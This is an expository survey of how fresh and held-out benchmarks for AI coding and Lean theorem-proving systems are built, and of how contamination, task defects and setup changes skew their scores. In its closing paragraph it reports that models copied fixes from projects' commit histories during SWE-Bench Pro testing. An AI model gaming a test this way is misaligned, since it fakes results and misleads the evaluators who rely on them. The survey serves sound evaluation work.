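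For the first SWE-rebench, Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on the human reviews from SWE-bench Verified and tested it on 413 examples. The model classified issues as clear or unclear with 79% accuracy. Because 329 of the 413 issues were clear, labeling every issue clear would have been 80% accurate. The model identified a fifth of the unclear issues, 42% of the tasks with poor tests, and 71% of the tasks that would take a programmer more than an hour.

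V2 uses three language models as judges and drops a task if any of them finds the issue too vague. Badertdinov and colleagues chose a prompt that rarely raises false alarms. In their test, 83% of the issues it flagged were vague according to human reviewers, but it caught only 10% of the vague ones. Three judges that each caught 10% would together catch at most about 30%, even if they never flagged the same issue.

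The V2 judges removed 20% of the tasks that reached them, while Li and colleagues' screening model removed 59%. The samples differ, and Li and colleagues screened issues before installing anything, but a gap this wide suggests the projects have different standards for a usable issue.

V2 also labels tasks that have more specific problems, such as tests that expect a function name the issue never gives. Given three attempts, GLM-4.7 solved 34% of a sample labelled clean and 6% of a sample labelled as having problems, although the fixes in both were similar in size. Keeping only the clean tasks makes the set fairer, but probably also easier. If the share of tasks labelled as having problems changes from month to month, the effect of this filtering on difficulty will change too.

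### Which projects and bugs survive

Mined sets favour well-known projects. For SWE-bench-Live, Zhang and colleagues considered only repositories with more than 1,000 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity), over 200 forks and over 200 issues and pull requests. They took tasks from 93 of the 2,609 repositories that qualified. The V2 team set lower minimums of 25 stars and 15 closed issues for the most common languages, because about 20% of repositories supply roughly 80% of the tasks. Filtering by popularity saves a great deal of computing, but models are likely to have trained on popular projects. Using a fresh issue from such a project ensures that the model hasn't seen the solution, but doesn't prevent repository leakage.

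Mining also favors projects that are easy to install. V2 accepts only software that runs in a single container, which excludes many systems that need a separate database or several cooperating services. RepoLaunch stops any command after 30 minutes, and Li and colleagues found that running out of time or memory was one of the main causes of failure. They expect more time and hardware to fix most of these cases. Without them, mined tasks will under-represent large systems that are slow to build, where a company might most want help.

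The tasks are unevenly spread over the projects that remain. In the first release of SWE-bench-Live, two projects supplied 238 of the 1,319 tasks: Conan, a package manager for C and C++, and cfn-lint, a checker for cloud configuration files. Another 17 projects supplied one task each. The original SWE-bench was even more uneven. Willison (2026) notes in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that 850 of its 2,294 tasks came from Django. A builder can limit this imbalance by capping the number of tasks per project, but this makes the set smaller.

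The mix of languages also affects scores. In a sample of V2 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 36.1% of the Python tasks but only 15.0% of the Go tasks. If one month's collection has a larger share of Go tasks than the last, scores will fall even if nothing else has changed. Any other property that affects difficulty can shift scores in the same way, so a builder should record the language, project and size of fix for every task and compare them across months.

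### Monthly windows on the SWE-rebench leaderboard

The full SWE-rebench collection is mostly for training models. For example, Nebius published the V2 tasks, which date from 2014 to 2025, for this purpose. Nebius keeps a separate leaderboard of recent Python tasks for comparing models.

The first leaderboard set had 294 tasks from 169 repositories. Every issue dated from 2025, and each fix could change at most three files and contain at most 500 words. Badertdinov and colleagues also excluded tasks their labelling model rated difficult. These limits make the leaderboard cheaper to run and probably fairer, but they restrict it to small and moderate repairs.

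Every model uses the same simple agent, a program that lets it run commands and edit files, with the same prompts and a context limit of 128,000 tokens. Nebius runs each model five times and averages the results. A particular model might score higher with another agent, but using a shared one makes it easier to attribute differences in score to the models. Commercial coding products such as Claude Code, which have their own agents, appear on the leaderboard for reference only.

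Users can choose the period the tasks come from. If any task in that period is older than a model's release, the leaderboard marks the model's result as possibly contaminated. The rule is cautious because it uses release dates rather than training cutoffs. For example, GPT-5.4's version date is 5 March 2026, so the rule marks its entire result for February.

After Nebius updated it in April 2026, the SWE-rebench leaderboard (2026) showed February results on 57 tasks from 46 repositories. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%, and the top 16 entries were within seven points of each other. The standard error of 0.66 points listed for Claude Opus 4.6 reflects only the variation between its five runs. With only 57 tasks, the choice of tasks alone gives a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Comparing models on the same tasks narrows this margin somewhat, but many of the rankings near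 the top could still be due to chance.

Scores from different months are even harder to compare. Kimi K2.5 solved 37.9% of the January 2026 tasks and 58.5% of the February tasks. The February tasks may have been easier, but Nebius had also changed the test. It removed a worked example from the prompt, dropped the 80-step limit, and began listing the functions that the hidden tests call for some tasks. Anyone who compared one model's January score with another's February score could mistake the effect of these changes for progress.

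Nebius also retires older models. The February results cover 34 entries, while another 63 have no score for that month. GPT-5, released in August 2025, left the leaderboard in January 2026. The leaderboard is therefore good for comparing contemporary models, but it often has no common set of tasks for successive generations. To compare generations, an evaluator has to run the older model again. Nebius makes this easier by offering 860 leaderboard tasks, sorted by month, with ready-made containers.

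### Frozen subsets of SWE-bench-Live

The first release of SWE-bench-Live, in spring 2025, had 1,319 Python tasks from 93 repositories. By June it had 1,565 tasks from 164 repositories, according to the project's website (SWE-bench-Live, 2025). The conference version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues gives 1,890 tasks from 223 repositories. In September 2025 the maintainers decided to add 50 tasks a month.

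SWE-bench-Live (2025) adds new tasks to its full set and leaves two smaller subsets, Lite and Verified, unchanged. This Verified subset is separate from OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified. According to its update notes, SWE-bench-Live freezes the two subsets so that every system on the leaderboard faces the same tasks and the cost of a run stays manageable.

However, the frozen subsets become less fresh as newer systems are trained, like any other fixed set. Lite contains 300 tasks, 50 for each month from October 2024 to March 2025. A system whose training data ended in late 2024 could not have trained on most of the solutions, while one with a cutoff in July 2025 could have trained on all of them. In December 2025, the maintainers published results for Claude 4.5 and warned that its training data might include the answers.

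The full set avoids this problem if the evaluator selects tasks by date, but at 50 new tasks a month, it takes six months to collect as many as Lite contains. By then, some of the systems being compared may have successors. A frozen subset is still useful for checking that a test setup gives the same results as before, or for comparing systems whose cutoffs are all earlier than its tasks.

### The same system on old and new tasks

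Builders of fresh task sets often run the same system on their own set and on SWE-bench Verified to compare the two. Badertdinov and colleagues did this in 2025 with seven open-weight models, using the leaderboard tasks from March and April of that year.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (%) | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2 | 21.9 |
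| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3 | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.9 | 3.2 |

Every model did worse on the fresh tasks, and Badertdinov and colleagues suggest that contamination may have inflated some of the Verified scores. The newer DeepSeek version was 4.5 points better than the older one on Verified, but no better on the fresh tasks. Contamination could explain this, but so could chance, since the percentages imply only 105 fresh tasks, too few to detect an improvement of that size reliably.

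Zhang and colleagues found a larger gap when they tested the OpenHands agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With identical settings, the system solved 43.20% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of those in SWE-bench-Live. They suspect that current systems are overfitted to SWE-bench.

It is tempting to read these gaps as the amount of leakage, but the sets differ in several other ways:

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench leaderboard, 2025 | SWE-bench-Live, first release |
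|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and repositories | 500 from 12 | 294 from 169 | 1,319 from 93 |
| Date of issues | 2023 or earlier | 2025 | January 2024 to April 2025 |
| Screening for unfair tasks | Three developers per task | Language model | Test runs only |
| Limit on the size of the fix | None | Three files, 500 words | None |

The human screening alone could explain much of the difference, because OpenAI's reviewers rejected about two thirds of the tasks they examined. SWE-rebench's introduction warns that scores on its tasks may be lower than on Verified because nobody has checked that every task is solvable.

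The reference fixes in SWE-bench-Live are also larger, changing 103 lines on average, about three times as many as in the original SWE-bench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with OpenHands solved 48% of the tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, and its success rate fell steeply for larger fixes.

Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of familiar repositories. The system solved 22.96% of the 216 tasks in their set that came from eight projects also in SWE-bench, compared with 18.89% of the rest. They take this as support for overfitting, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The system did about half as well on the new tasks from those eight projects as it did on SWE-bench Verified, so familiarity with the projects explains little of the gap between the two sets. The comparison is imperfect because the eight projects do not include Django, the largest source of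 tasks in SWE-bench.

The dates also make a simple leakage explanation less convincing. The version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet tested dates from 19 February 2025, so most of the SWE-bench-Live tasks were already public when it came out. Its success rate was also fairly steady across the five quarters the tasks came from. It should have been noticeably higher on the older tasks if having a solution online before the model's release were enough to raise the score much. Solutions to SWE-bench tasks had been online for longer and in more copies, which may have made them easier to memorise, but the comparison cannot separate that effect from the difference in difficulty. Separating them requires a further control, such as a second system whose cutoff does not fall between the two sets.

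Li and colleagues make a similar comparison across time. They infer that models have become stronger because the best recent model averages over 35% on their new tasks, while older models scored around 15% on SWE-bench-Live. That is surely true, but the 20-point difference does not measure the improvement, because the older figure comes from Python tasks and the newer one mostly from other languages.

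Comparisons with SWE-bench Verified will become less informative as systems improve. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97%, and Vals AI no longer tests new models on the set. Suppose a future system makes no mistakes, but a fifth of the tasks in a mined set have vague issues or tests that reject correct fixes. The system would score about 80% on the mined set and close to 100% on a carefully checked one, a gap of about 20 points without any leakage.

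## Collecting fresh proof tasks

A proof task is simpler to build than a repair task because the builder only has to supply a formal statement and the definitions it uses, and does not need to know a proof. The hard part is finding enough statements whose proofs could not have been in the training data of any compared system. Builders have taken statements from four sources.

| Source of tasks | Date to check | Existing proof | Main drawback |
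|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems newly added to a library | When the theorem entered the library | Formal | Many are trivial or resemble their neighbours |
| Projects begun after the cutoff | First public version of the project | Formal | The mathematics is usually much older |
| New competition problems | Day of the competition | Informal | Only a few problems a year |
| Gaps in unfinished projects | When the gap appeared, and when someone filled it | Often none | Some gaps may be impossible to fill |

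### Theorems newly added to a library

*Proof Artifact Co-Training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (Han, Rute and colleagues, 2021) includes an early test on new library theorems. The researchers trained a language model on Mathlib and first tested it on 3,071 theorems picked at random from the same library. The model had not trained on the proofs of those theorems, but it may have trained on later proofs that use them as lemmas. Mathlib gained 2,807 theorems in the five weeks between data collection and the writing of the paper, so the researchers tested the model on those as well. For comparison, they also ran two simple methods: `refl`, the older Lean 3 form of the `rfl` tactic, and a search through a fixed list of tactics.

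| Method | Random theorems proved (%) | New theorems proved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| `refl` alone | 1.1 | 11.6 |
| Search with fixed tactics | 9.9 | 21.8 |
| Language model | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The language model did worse on the new theorems than on the older ones, which Han and colleagues attribute to new definitions that were not in its training data. The simple methods did better on the new theorems than on the older ones, because people who add a definition to a library tend to add a batch of trivial lemmas about it.

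The model's pass rate fell from 48.4% on the random theorems to 37.1% on the new ones, which understates its trouble with unfamiliar material. It proved 94% of the new theorems that `refl` could prove and about 30% of the rest, compared with just under half of the random ones. Anyone who collects tasks this way should run the simplest tactics first and separately report the theorems those tactics prove.

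Hu, Zhu and Welleck (2024) built the *miniCTX* benchmark partly from new library theorems. Its 762 theorems are split evenly between validation and testing. From Mathlib and SciLean, a library for scientific computing, they took only theorems added since March 2024. They assumed that the tested model had finished training before April, so theorems from March may have been in its training data. For Mathlib, they also used only changes that did nothing but add theorems, because an old theorem that someone had moved or renamed could otherwise look new.

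The rest of miniCTX has weaker protection. Some theorems come from projects that began in late 2023 or early 2024, and 90 come from Lean code for *How to Prove It*, a textbook whose third edition dates from 2019.

Hu and colleagues wrote a program called NTP-TOOLKIT to keep the benchmark up to date. Given the address and version of a Lean project, the program extracts each theorem and everything that precedes it in its file. It also records when the theorem first appeared and which earlier results its proof uses. An evaluator can then keep only the theorems dated after the cutoffs.

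A recent task can still contain older material. Hu and colleagues distinguish between tasks where only the proof is unseen, tasks where the surrounding code is also unseen, and tasks from an entirely unseen project. A theorem added to Mathlib yesterday is usually of the first kind, so using it as a task rules out solution leakage but not repository leakage.

### Definitions that exist only in one project

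Competition problems use standard mathematics, but a theorem from a real project often depends on definitions that exist nowhere else. In one miniCTX project, the developers define a rectangle in the complex plane by two opposite corners and then prove lemmas about it. A system that has never seen this definition needs to read it before it can prove the lemmas.

GPT-4o proved 11.7% of the miniCTX test theorems from the statement alone and 27.1% when it also got the preceding part of the file. Part of the gain came from imitating earlier proofs. In one file, it proved 22% of the theorems when it saw only the statements of earlier lemmas and 34% when it also saw their proofs. Another model proved a fact about the right end of an interval by slightly changing the preceding proof, which was about the left end. A theorem can therefore be new by date even when most of its proof is already in the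 prompt.

The evaluator chooses how much of the project to include, and should make the same choice for every system. The strict extraction rules for *TaoBench* (2026), for example, require a single file that compiles, with exact copies of the textbook's own definitions, but only those the target theorem depends on. This leaves out unrelated material from the same chapter and any hints it might contain.

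### Projects begun after the cutoff

Using a whole project that started after the cutoff also prevents repository leakage. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues did this in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (2024) for RLM25, a set of 619 theorems from six Lean research projects. Each project has a blueprint, a document that links informal statements to their Lean versions. RLM25 tests whether a model can translate the informal statements into Lean and doesn't require it to prove them.

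The projects' first commits (saved versions) date from 20 October 2023 to 22 March 2024, and the project leaders confirmed that these were the first public appearances. Two of the tested models have earlier dates. Llama 3 8B had a cutoff of March 2023, and Llemma 7B came out in August 2023. It is less certain that GPT-4o had seen none of the projects, because its cutoff was October 2023. If that means the end of the month, the earliest project, on Carleson's theorem about Fourier series, had already been public for eleven days. The project's developers presumably wrote most of its 111 theorems later, but its starting date does not prove this.

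*RLMEval* (Poiroux, Bosselut and Kunčak, 2025) used 613 theorems from the same six projects as proof tasks. It included the main theorems, whose human proofs average 16.6 lines, and left out the auxiliary lemmas, whose proofs average 6.6. The best of five models, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, proved 10.3% of the theorems with 128 attempts at each and an informal proof as a guide. Its pass rate rose to 16.7% when it could use the projects' auxiliary lemmas. On miniF2F, it had proved over 75% with only 32 attempts.

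By the time RLMEval appeared, the projects had been public for at least a year and a half, and only Llemma was certain to predate them. RLMEval points out that leakage could only have raised scores that were already low. That is a good argument that the tasks were hard for these models, but comparisons between the models could still be unfair, since a newer prover may have seen more of the projects than an older one. The researchers planned to release versions with newer projects every year.

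### New competition problems

Many older competition problems already have formal solutions online. Hu and colleagues found complete solutions on GitHub for at least 84 of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, and 72 of those were in the benchmark's original repository.

Competition organisers keep new problems secret until the day of the contest, so each problem has an exact publication date. Organisers of contests between automated provers have long taken a similar precaution. CASC, the main annual contest, draws its problems from a public library called TPTP, and the organisers withhold the version with the newest problems until entrants have submitted their systems.

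Each new Putnam competition or International Mathematical Olympiad provides new problems for testing language models. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026) describes a simple agent of the same name that lets a model edit a Lean file, read the error messages and keep trying until it succeeds or reaches a spending limit. With this agent, GPT-5.2 solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam for $565 in total, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six from the 2026 Olympiad for about $8 per problem.

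GPT-5.6 Sol came out shortly before the Olympiad. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December 2025, five days after the Putnam, so its release date alone does not rule out exposure to the problems. However, its training data almost certainly ended well before the competition.

A set of competition problems can stop being fresh within weeks. Claude Opus 4.5, released before the 2025 Putnam, solved 7 of the 12 problems, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 11. But Opus 4.7 has a stated cutoff of January 2026, and by then solutions had been public for weeks. The two models also worked from different Lean translations of the problems. The four extra solutions could come from greater skill, from published solutions in the training data, or from formal statements that were easier to prove.

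Competitions also supply few problems, and people have to translate each one into Lean before a system can attempt it. Now that several models solve every problem, evaluators can rank those models only by cost or time. Gemini 3.1 Pro also solved all six Olympiad problems, but at about $54 per problem.

### Gaps that nobody has filled

Lean users write `sorry` wherever a proof is missing. Lean still accepts the file, so a team can outline a large proof and fill in the gaps later. Active projects contain thousands of these gaps, and many have no published solution for a model to memorise.

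*SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) turned gaps in unfinished proofs into proof tasks. One gap comes from the middle of a proof of the intermediate value theorem in a teaching project. In this proof, *f* is a continuous function with *f*(*a*) < 0, and *c* is the least upper bound of the points between *a* and *b* where *f* is negative. Earlier steps show that *a* ≠ *c*, and the missing step is to prove that *a* < *c*. Since *a* is one of the points where *f* is negative, *a* ≤ *c*, and because *a* ≠ *c*, it follows that *a* < *c*. Other gaps are entire theorems, such as the correctness of a multiplication routine used in cryptography.

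Letson and colleagues started with projects listed in Reservoir, Lean's package registry, and kept 78 that were public and had changed since January 2025. They collected gaps, such as missing proofs and definitions, from the latest version of every branch, including unfinished work. They kept a gap only if the project compiled and the missing part was a proof. They excluded missing definitions because a computer cannot judge whether a definition is the intended one. After they removed duplicates, the January 2026 snapshot had 5,663 gaps.

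For testing, they took 1,000 of the newest gaps, cycling through the projects so that none supplied more than 21. Of these gaps, 562 came from formalisation projects, 216 from teaching projects, 89 from libraries, 85 from software tools and 48 from existing benchmarks.

Some of the missing proofs are for problems that have already been solved. The full snapshot includes all 488 miniF2F statements, whose proofs were left blank on purpose, but the test sample has only 20 of them. Many of the teaching exercises follow directly from a single Mathlib theorem.

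The dates can also be too recent. They come from Git's record of when each line last changed, so reformatting an old file can make its gaps look new. When the same gap appeared several times, Letson and colleagues kept the most recent copy. A builder who wants to rule out exposure should record the earliest copy.

A program checks each answer by inserting it into the project and compiling the file. The file must then have exactly one fewer gap, and the remaining gaps must be unchanged. The table shows the percentage of the 1,000 test tasks that each approach solved.

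| Approach | One attempt | 32 separate attempts | Up to 16 attempts with error messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tactics | 8.4 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2 | 13.2 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.8 | 15.4 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.8 | 20.5 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with library search | – | – | 30.3 |

Together, all the approaches solved 35.7% of the tasks. Error messages helped more than extra attempts, and the fixed tactics solved some tasks that no language model could. Library search did not always help. On a task about random processes, the agent with search kept looking for a suitable theorem, while the same model without search read the local definition and built the proof directly.

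These scores are almost a year old, and they depend heavily on the agent. The best agent in the table was partly modelled on AxProverBase. Moalla and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash, limited to $20 per problem, solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems with AxProverBase and 69 with h1. Letson and colleagues also barred systems from adding helper lemmas or importing more of the library. Current models with a better agent would probably solve many more of the tasks.

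### Tasks that may have no proof

Nobody knows how many of the other 643 tasks have a solution. The author of a theorem may have forgotten an assumption, or a step in a planned proof may be false. If a share *u* of the tasks is impossible and a system solves a share *p* of the rest, its pass rate is

(1 − *u*) × *p*.

If 40% of the tasks were impossible, the best agent, which solved 30.3% of all tasks, would have solved about half of the possible ones. The results show only that no more than 64.3% of the tasks are impossible.

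When two systems attempt the same snapshot, impossible tasks do not change the systems' ranking or the ratio of their scores, but they do affect comparisons between snapshots. If the share of impossible tasks, *u*, fell from 40% to 20%, the score of a system that always solves half of the possible tasks would rise from 30% to 40%, even though the system had not improved.

One way to find impossible tasks is to let systems try to disprove statements, as Letson and colleagues suggest for future work. Moalla and colleagues did this with 236 statements listed as open in Formal Conjectures, a collection of research problems in Lean. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 proved eight of them, two only after the researchers had corrected the statements. It also found short disproofs of faulty statements, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture with a missing assumption. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*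 (2026) presents such defects as systematic in popular Lean datasets. If a system finds neither a proof nor a disproof, this method doesn't show whether the task is possible.

Another way is to wait for people to prove the tasks, as contributors to the Carleson project eventually did when they filled all of its gaps. An evaluator could save the systems' original answers and later rescore them on only the proved tasks. Those will probably be the easier ones, however, and later systems could be trained on the new proofs.

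### Snapshots and contamination in SorryDB

Letson and colleagues plan to publish a snapshot every six months and leave it unchanged. Each is named for its year and month, so the January 2026 snapshot is SorryDB-2601. Each snapshot records the exact version of the project and the lines where each gap appears, so others can repeat a test years later.

Three measures have been proposed against contamination. Evaluators can select proof gaps by date. They can also compare fingerprints of the goals to find any that appeared in an earlier snapshot or in known training data, though an exact fingerprint will miss a reworded goal. Finally, the maintainers publish the list of projects so that others can check it against training data and the maintainers can drop suspect projects from later snapshots.

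Even together, these measures do not record when someone fills a gap, which the evaluator needs to know for systems trained after the snapshot. A gap from 2023 that is still open on the day of the test may have no public solution, while one from December 2025 may have had a solution within weeks.

Solutions can also come from outside the project. In the test sample, 21 tasks come from a project at Imperial College London to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists Anthropic's Lean proof of the theorem, released on 4 September 2026. The training data of a system trained after that date may include proofs of closely related results, even if the gaps in the Imperial project remain unfilled.

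Letson and colleagues expect the remaining gaps to become harder as mathematicians use AI systems to fill the easy ones. That would keep the set challenging but also make scores from different snapshots harder to compare.

### New formal statements of old mathematics

Most fresh proof tasks, apart from new competition problems and open conjectures, concern mathematics published long ago. One of the RLM25 projects, for example, is about the prime number theorem, first proved in 1896.

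Old mathematics is suitable for some purposes. For *AutoformBench*, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) had experts write new Lean statements for 341 theorems from 24 advanced texts, most of them open course materials from MIT. They chose theorems that need some theory missing from Mathlib, so the systems had to build that theory themselves and could spend up to $200 per task. They published the set in November 2026, after all nine models they tested had come out.

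| Model | Tasks solved (of 341) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 |

By late 2026, the best system could formally prove 82% of a set of difficult textbook theorems. The older competition sets no longer distinguish between the leading systems. *Numina Fuse* (2026) cites a leaderboard on which several systems had solved all 672 problems in *PutnamBench* by September.

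Two of the models attempted a sample of 72 tasks three times, and each got the same result every time on 69 of them, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the 61 tasks between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. But Opus 5 ran at its maximum reasoning effort and Opus 4.8 at a lower setting, which may account for part of the gap.

Arnal and colleagues also tested whether giving models the textbook's proof helped. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the proof and 200 without it, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 and 133. They attribute the small difference to the models' strong knowledge of mathematics. The experiment cannot show whether the models remember the proofs or can work them out. AutoformBench is therefore a good test of whether a system can build formal theory around known mathematics, but a weak one of whether it can discover a proof.

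### Library versions

Lean and Mathlib developers constantly rename theorems, move files and change how tactics behave, so a proof that works in one version may fail in another. All the miniCTX theorems use Lean 4.7.0, from spring 2024. The newest gaps in SorryDB-2601 use a preview of version 4.27, AutoformBench uses 4.32.2, and Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses 4.33.1.

Fresh tasks usually require recent versions of the proof assistant, which puts older provers at a disadvantage even without leakage. On SorryDB, two models trained specifically for Lean proofs, Kimina Prover and Goedel Prover V2, solved only 7.7% and 11.3% of the tasks in 32 attempts. Letson and colleagues suggest that training on older Lean versions may partly explain these results. They did not test this, and the models' focus on competition problems and complete theorems may matter as much.

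Error messages can make up for some of this disadvantage, because a system that learns that a theorem's name no longer exists can look for the new one. In Arnal and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 of the 230 tasks that had a single gap, but only six when it had to answer in one go, without running Lean or searching the library. Outdated names are only one kind of error that a system can correct with such feedback, but a prover designed to write a whole proof at once cannot correct any of them.

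Most builders fix the proof assistant's version, which makes results repeatable, but systems still differ in how much code for that version they were trained on. A task set that stays on Lean 4.7.0 may put a model from late 2026 at a disadvantage, since much of the Lean code in the model's training data was written for later versions.

Short, self-contained statements can move between Lean versions. Poiroux and colleagues corrected ProofNet, an older set of undergraduate exercises, and made it work in every version from 4.7.0 to a preview of 4.16. An evaluator could use such a set to run each prover on the version it handles best. Tasks inside a large project are much harder to move, because the whole project would have to change with them. For those, the evaluator can tell every system which version it is working with, let it search the matching version of the library and run Lean, and record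 how many failures come from outdated names or syntax.

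## Fixed held-out sets and cleaned-up older sets

Evaluators have to collect fresh tasks for each new generation of systems, and by then the older systems may no longer be available to test on them. A fixed set avoids this problem because systems tested two years apart attempt the same tasks. However, its makers need a way other than dates to keep the answers out of training data.

### Ways to keep tasks out of training

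An easy way to help keep a task set out of training data is to put a marker string, a unique sequence of characters, in every file. Developers can then search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. This works only if developers do the search and copies of the set keep the string. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022, has such a string, yet OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data.

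Makers can also publish the tasks in a password-protected archive with the password beside it. This keeps out automatic crawlers, but anyone can still unpack the files and post them elsewhere. Neither method gives much protection to repair tasks from public projects, because the reference patch is also in the project's own repository, with no marker or password.

Another option is to collect the tasks after entrants have submitted their systems, as the organisers of the CASC prover contest do with new problems. The Konwinski Prize did this for software repair. Entries for its first round closed in March 2025, and the organisers built the test from GitHub issues raised after that date. No submitted system could have been trained on the answers, whatever its stated training cutoff.

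The winning entry solved 7.5% of the tasks, far below the scores on SWE-bench Verified at the time, but entrants had to use open models on limited hardware without internet access. Wrong patches also lost points, so it made sense to skip difficult tasks. The low score is therefore weak evidence about leakage. The design also excludes any model whose developer will not hand it over, including most of the leading ones.

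Builders of proof task sets can use theorems that have no public proof in the target language. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes a validation set of 771 theorems from a textbook on bounded arithmetic and from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant. The Mizar theorems were chosen for having the longest proofs. A system receives a theorem and its proof in ordinary language and has to write both in Lean. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got 41.9% of the theorems right within four attempts, and 79.8% when it could use AIProver, the researchers' own system.

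As far as Jana and colleagues know, there were no Lean proofs of these theorems on the web for a system to copy. The Mizar proofs are public, however, so a model trained on them would only have to translate them into Lean. AIProver's training data included tens of thousands of Mizar theorems, which may have given it an advantage over the systems it was compared with. Once someone publishes Lean proofs of these theorems, future systems could copy them, and the tested systems have already written hundreds.

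### The three parts of SWE-Bench Pro

The largest attempt to protect a fixed set of repair tasks is SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks in three parts:

| Part | Tasks | Repositories | Code | Tasks published? | Results published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Public, copyleft licence | Yes | Yes |
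| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Public, copyleft licence | No | No |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Private, bought from startups | No | Yes |

The tasks are larger than those in SWE-bench Verified. Each reference patch changes at least 10 lines, and the average is 107 lines across four files. People rewrote each issue description and added a list of requirements and the names of any functions the tests call. In one experiment, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with those additions, compared with 8.4% from the description alone.

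The public and held-out parts use only projects with copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to release it under the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect companies to leave this code out of training data to avoid legal trouble, whereas code under permissive licences such as MIT or Apache is an obvious choice.

That expectation is hard to check, because developers rarely disclose which repositories they use. On Hacker News, one of the benchmark's authors called the licence "a best attempt at decontamination" and pointed to the commercial part for real protection. A commenter who claimed to have worked on the matter at Google wrote that the company tries not to train on such code. In February 2026, OpenAI applied its memory probes to the public part and found fewer and milder cases of contamination than in SWE-bench Verified.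 No model reproduced a complete reference patch. The licence may well have helped, but the benchmark was also newer, and long patches are harder to reproduce from memory.

### The gap between public and commercial scores

Every model with a score on both parts has done worse on the commercial one. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the commercial ones, and GPT-5 at medium effort solved 23.3% and 14.9%. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*, a page by a company that sells coding tools, gives more recent scores from Scale's two leaderboards. Four models ran with the same agent software on both:

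| Model | Public (%) | Commercial (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5 | 51.5 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1 | 43.4 | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0 | 44.7 | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9 | 47.1 | 4.8 |

The commercial scores have margins of error of about ±6 points, so the difference for Claude Opus 4.6 could be chance, but the difference for GPT-5.4 is too large for chance to explain.

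Some published gaps are much larger because the two runs had different limits. Morph lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 42.7% on the public part and 9.1% on the commercial part, but the public score comes from a run with up to 250 steps and no cost limit. With the limits Scale used for its launch comparison, 50 steps and $2 per task, Sonnet 4 solved 17.6% of the public tasks, which reduces the gap from 33.6 points to 8.5.

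Even a gap found in a fair comparison does not measure leakage, because startup code may be harder to work on. It may have less documentation and more unwritten rules than a popular open-source project.

The held-out part would make a better comparison because it comes from the same kind of project as the public part. *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests* recounts that Scale AI had already used this approach in mathematics, writing a new set of school problems, GSM1k, partly to show that some models were overfitted to GSM8k. If a system did much better on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro than on the held-out part, its developers had probably tuned it to the published tasks. The comparison could not reveal training on the projects themselves, because the code behind both parts is public. However, the official leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, states that the held-out results will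 not appear on the public leaderboards.

### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The 23.3% is the launch score of GPT-5 at medium effort, with 50 steps and $2 per task. Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro*, a copy of an earlier leaderboard summary, attributes the 80.3% to Claude Fable 5 running in Anthropic's agent software.

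GPT-5 at high effort solved 25.9% of the tasks under the launch limits and 41.8% with 250 steps and no cost cap. Looser limits can therefore produce more than a quarter of the 57-point rise without any change to the model. Anthropic's agent software probably added more, since developers adapt their agents to their own models.

The two models also differ in whether they could have trained on the published benchmark. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a month before Scale AI published the tasks and reference patches. Claude Fable 5 has a stated cutoff of January 2026, four months after publication, so it could have trained on them, though nobody has shown that it did.

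According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because models had copied fixes from the projects' commit histories during testing. OpenAI had recommended the set in February but withdrew its recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the public tasks were defective.

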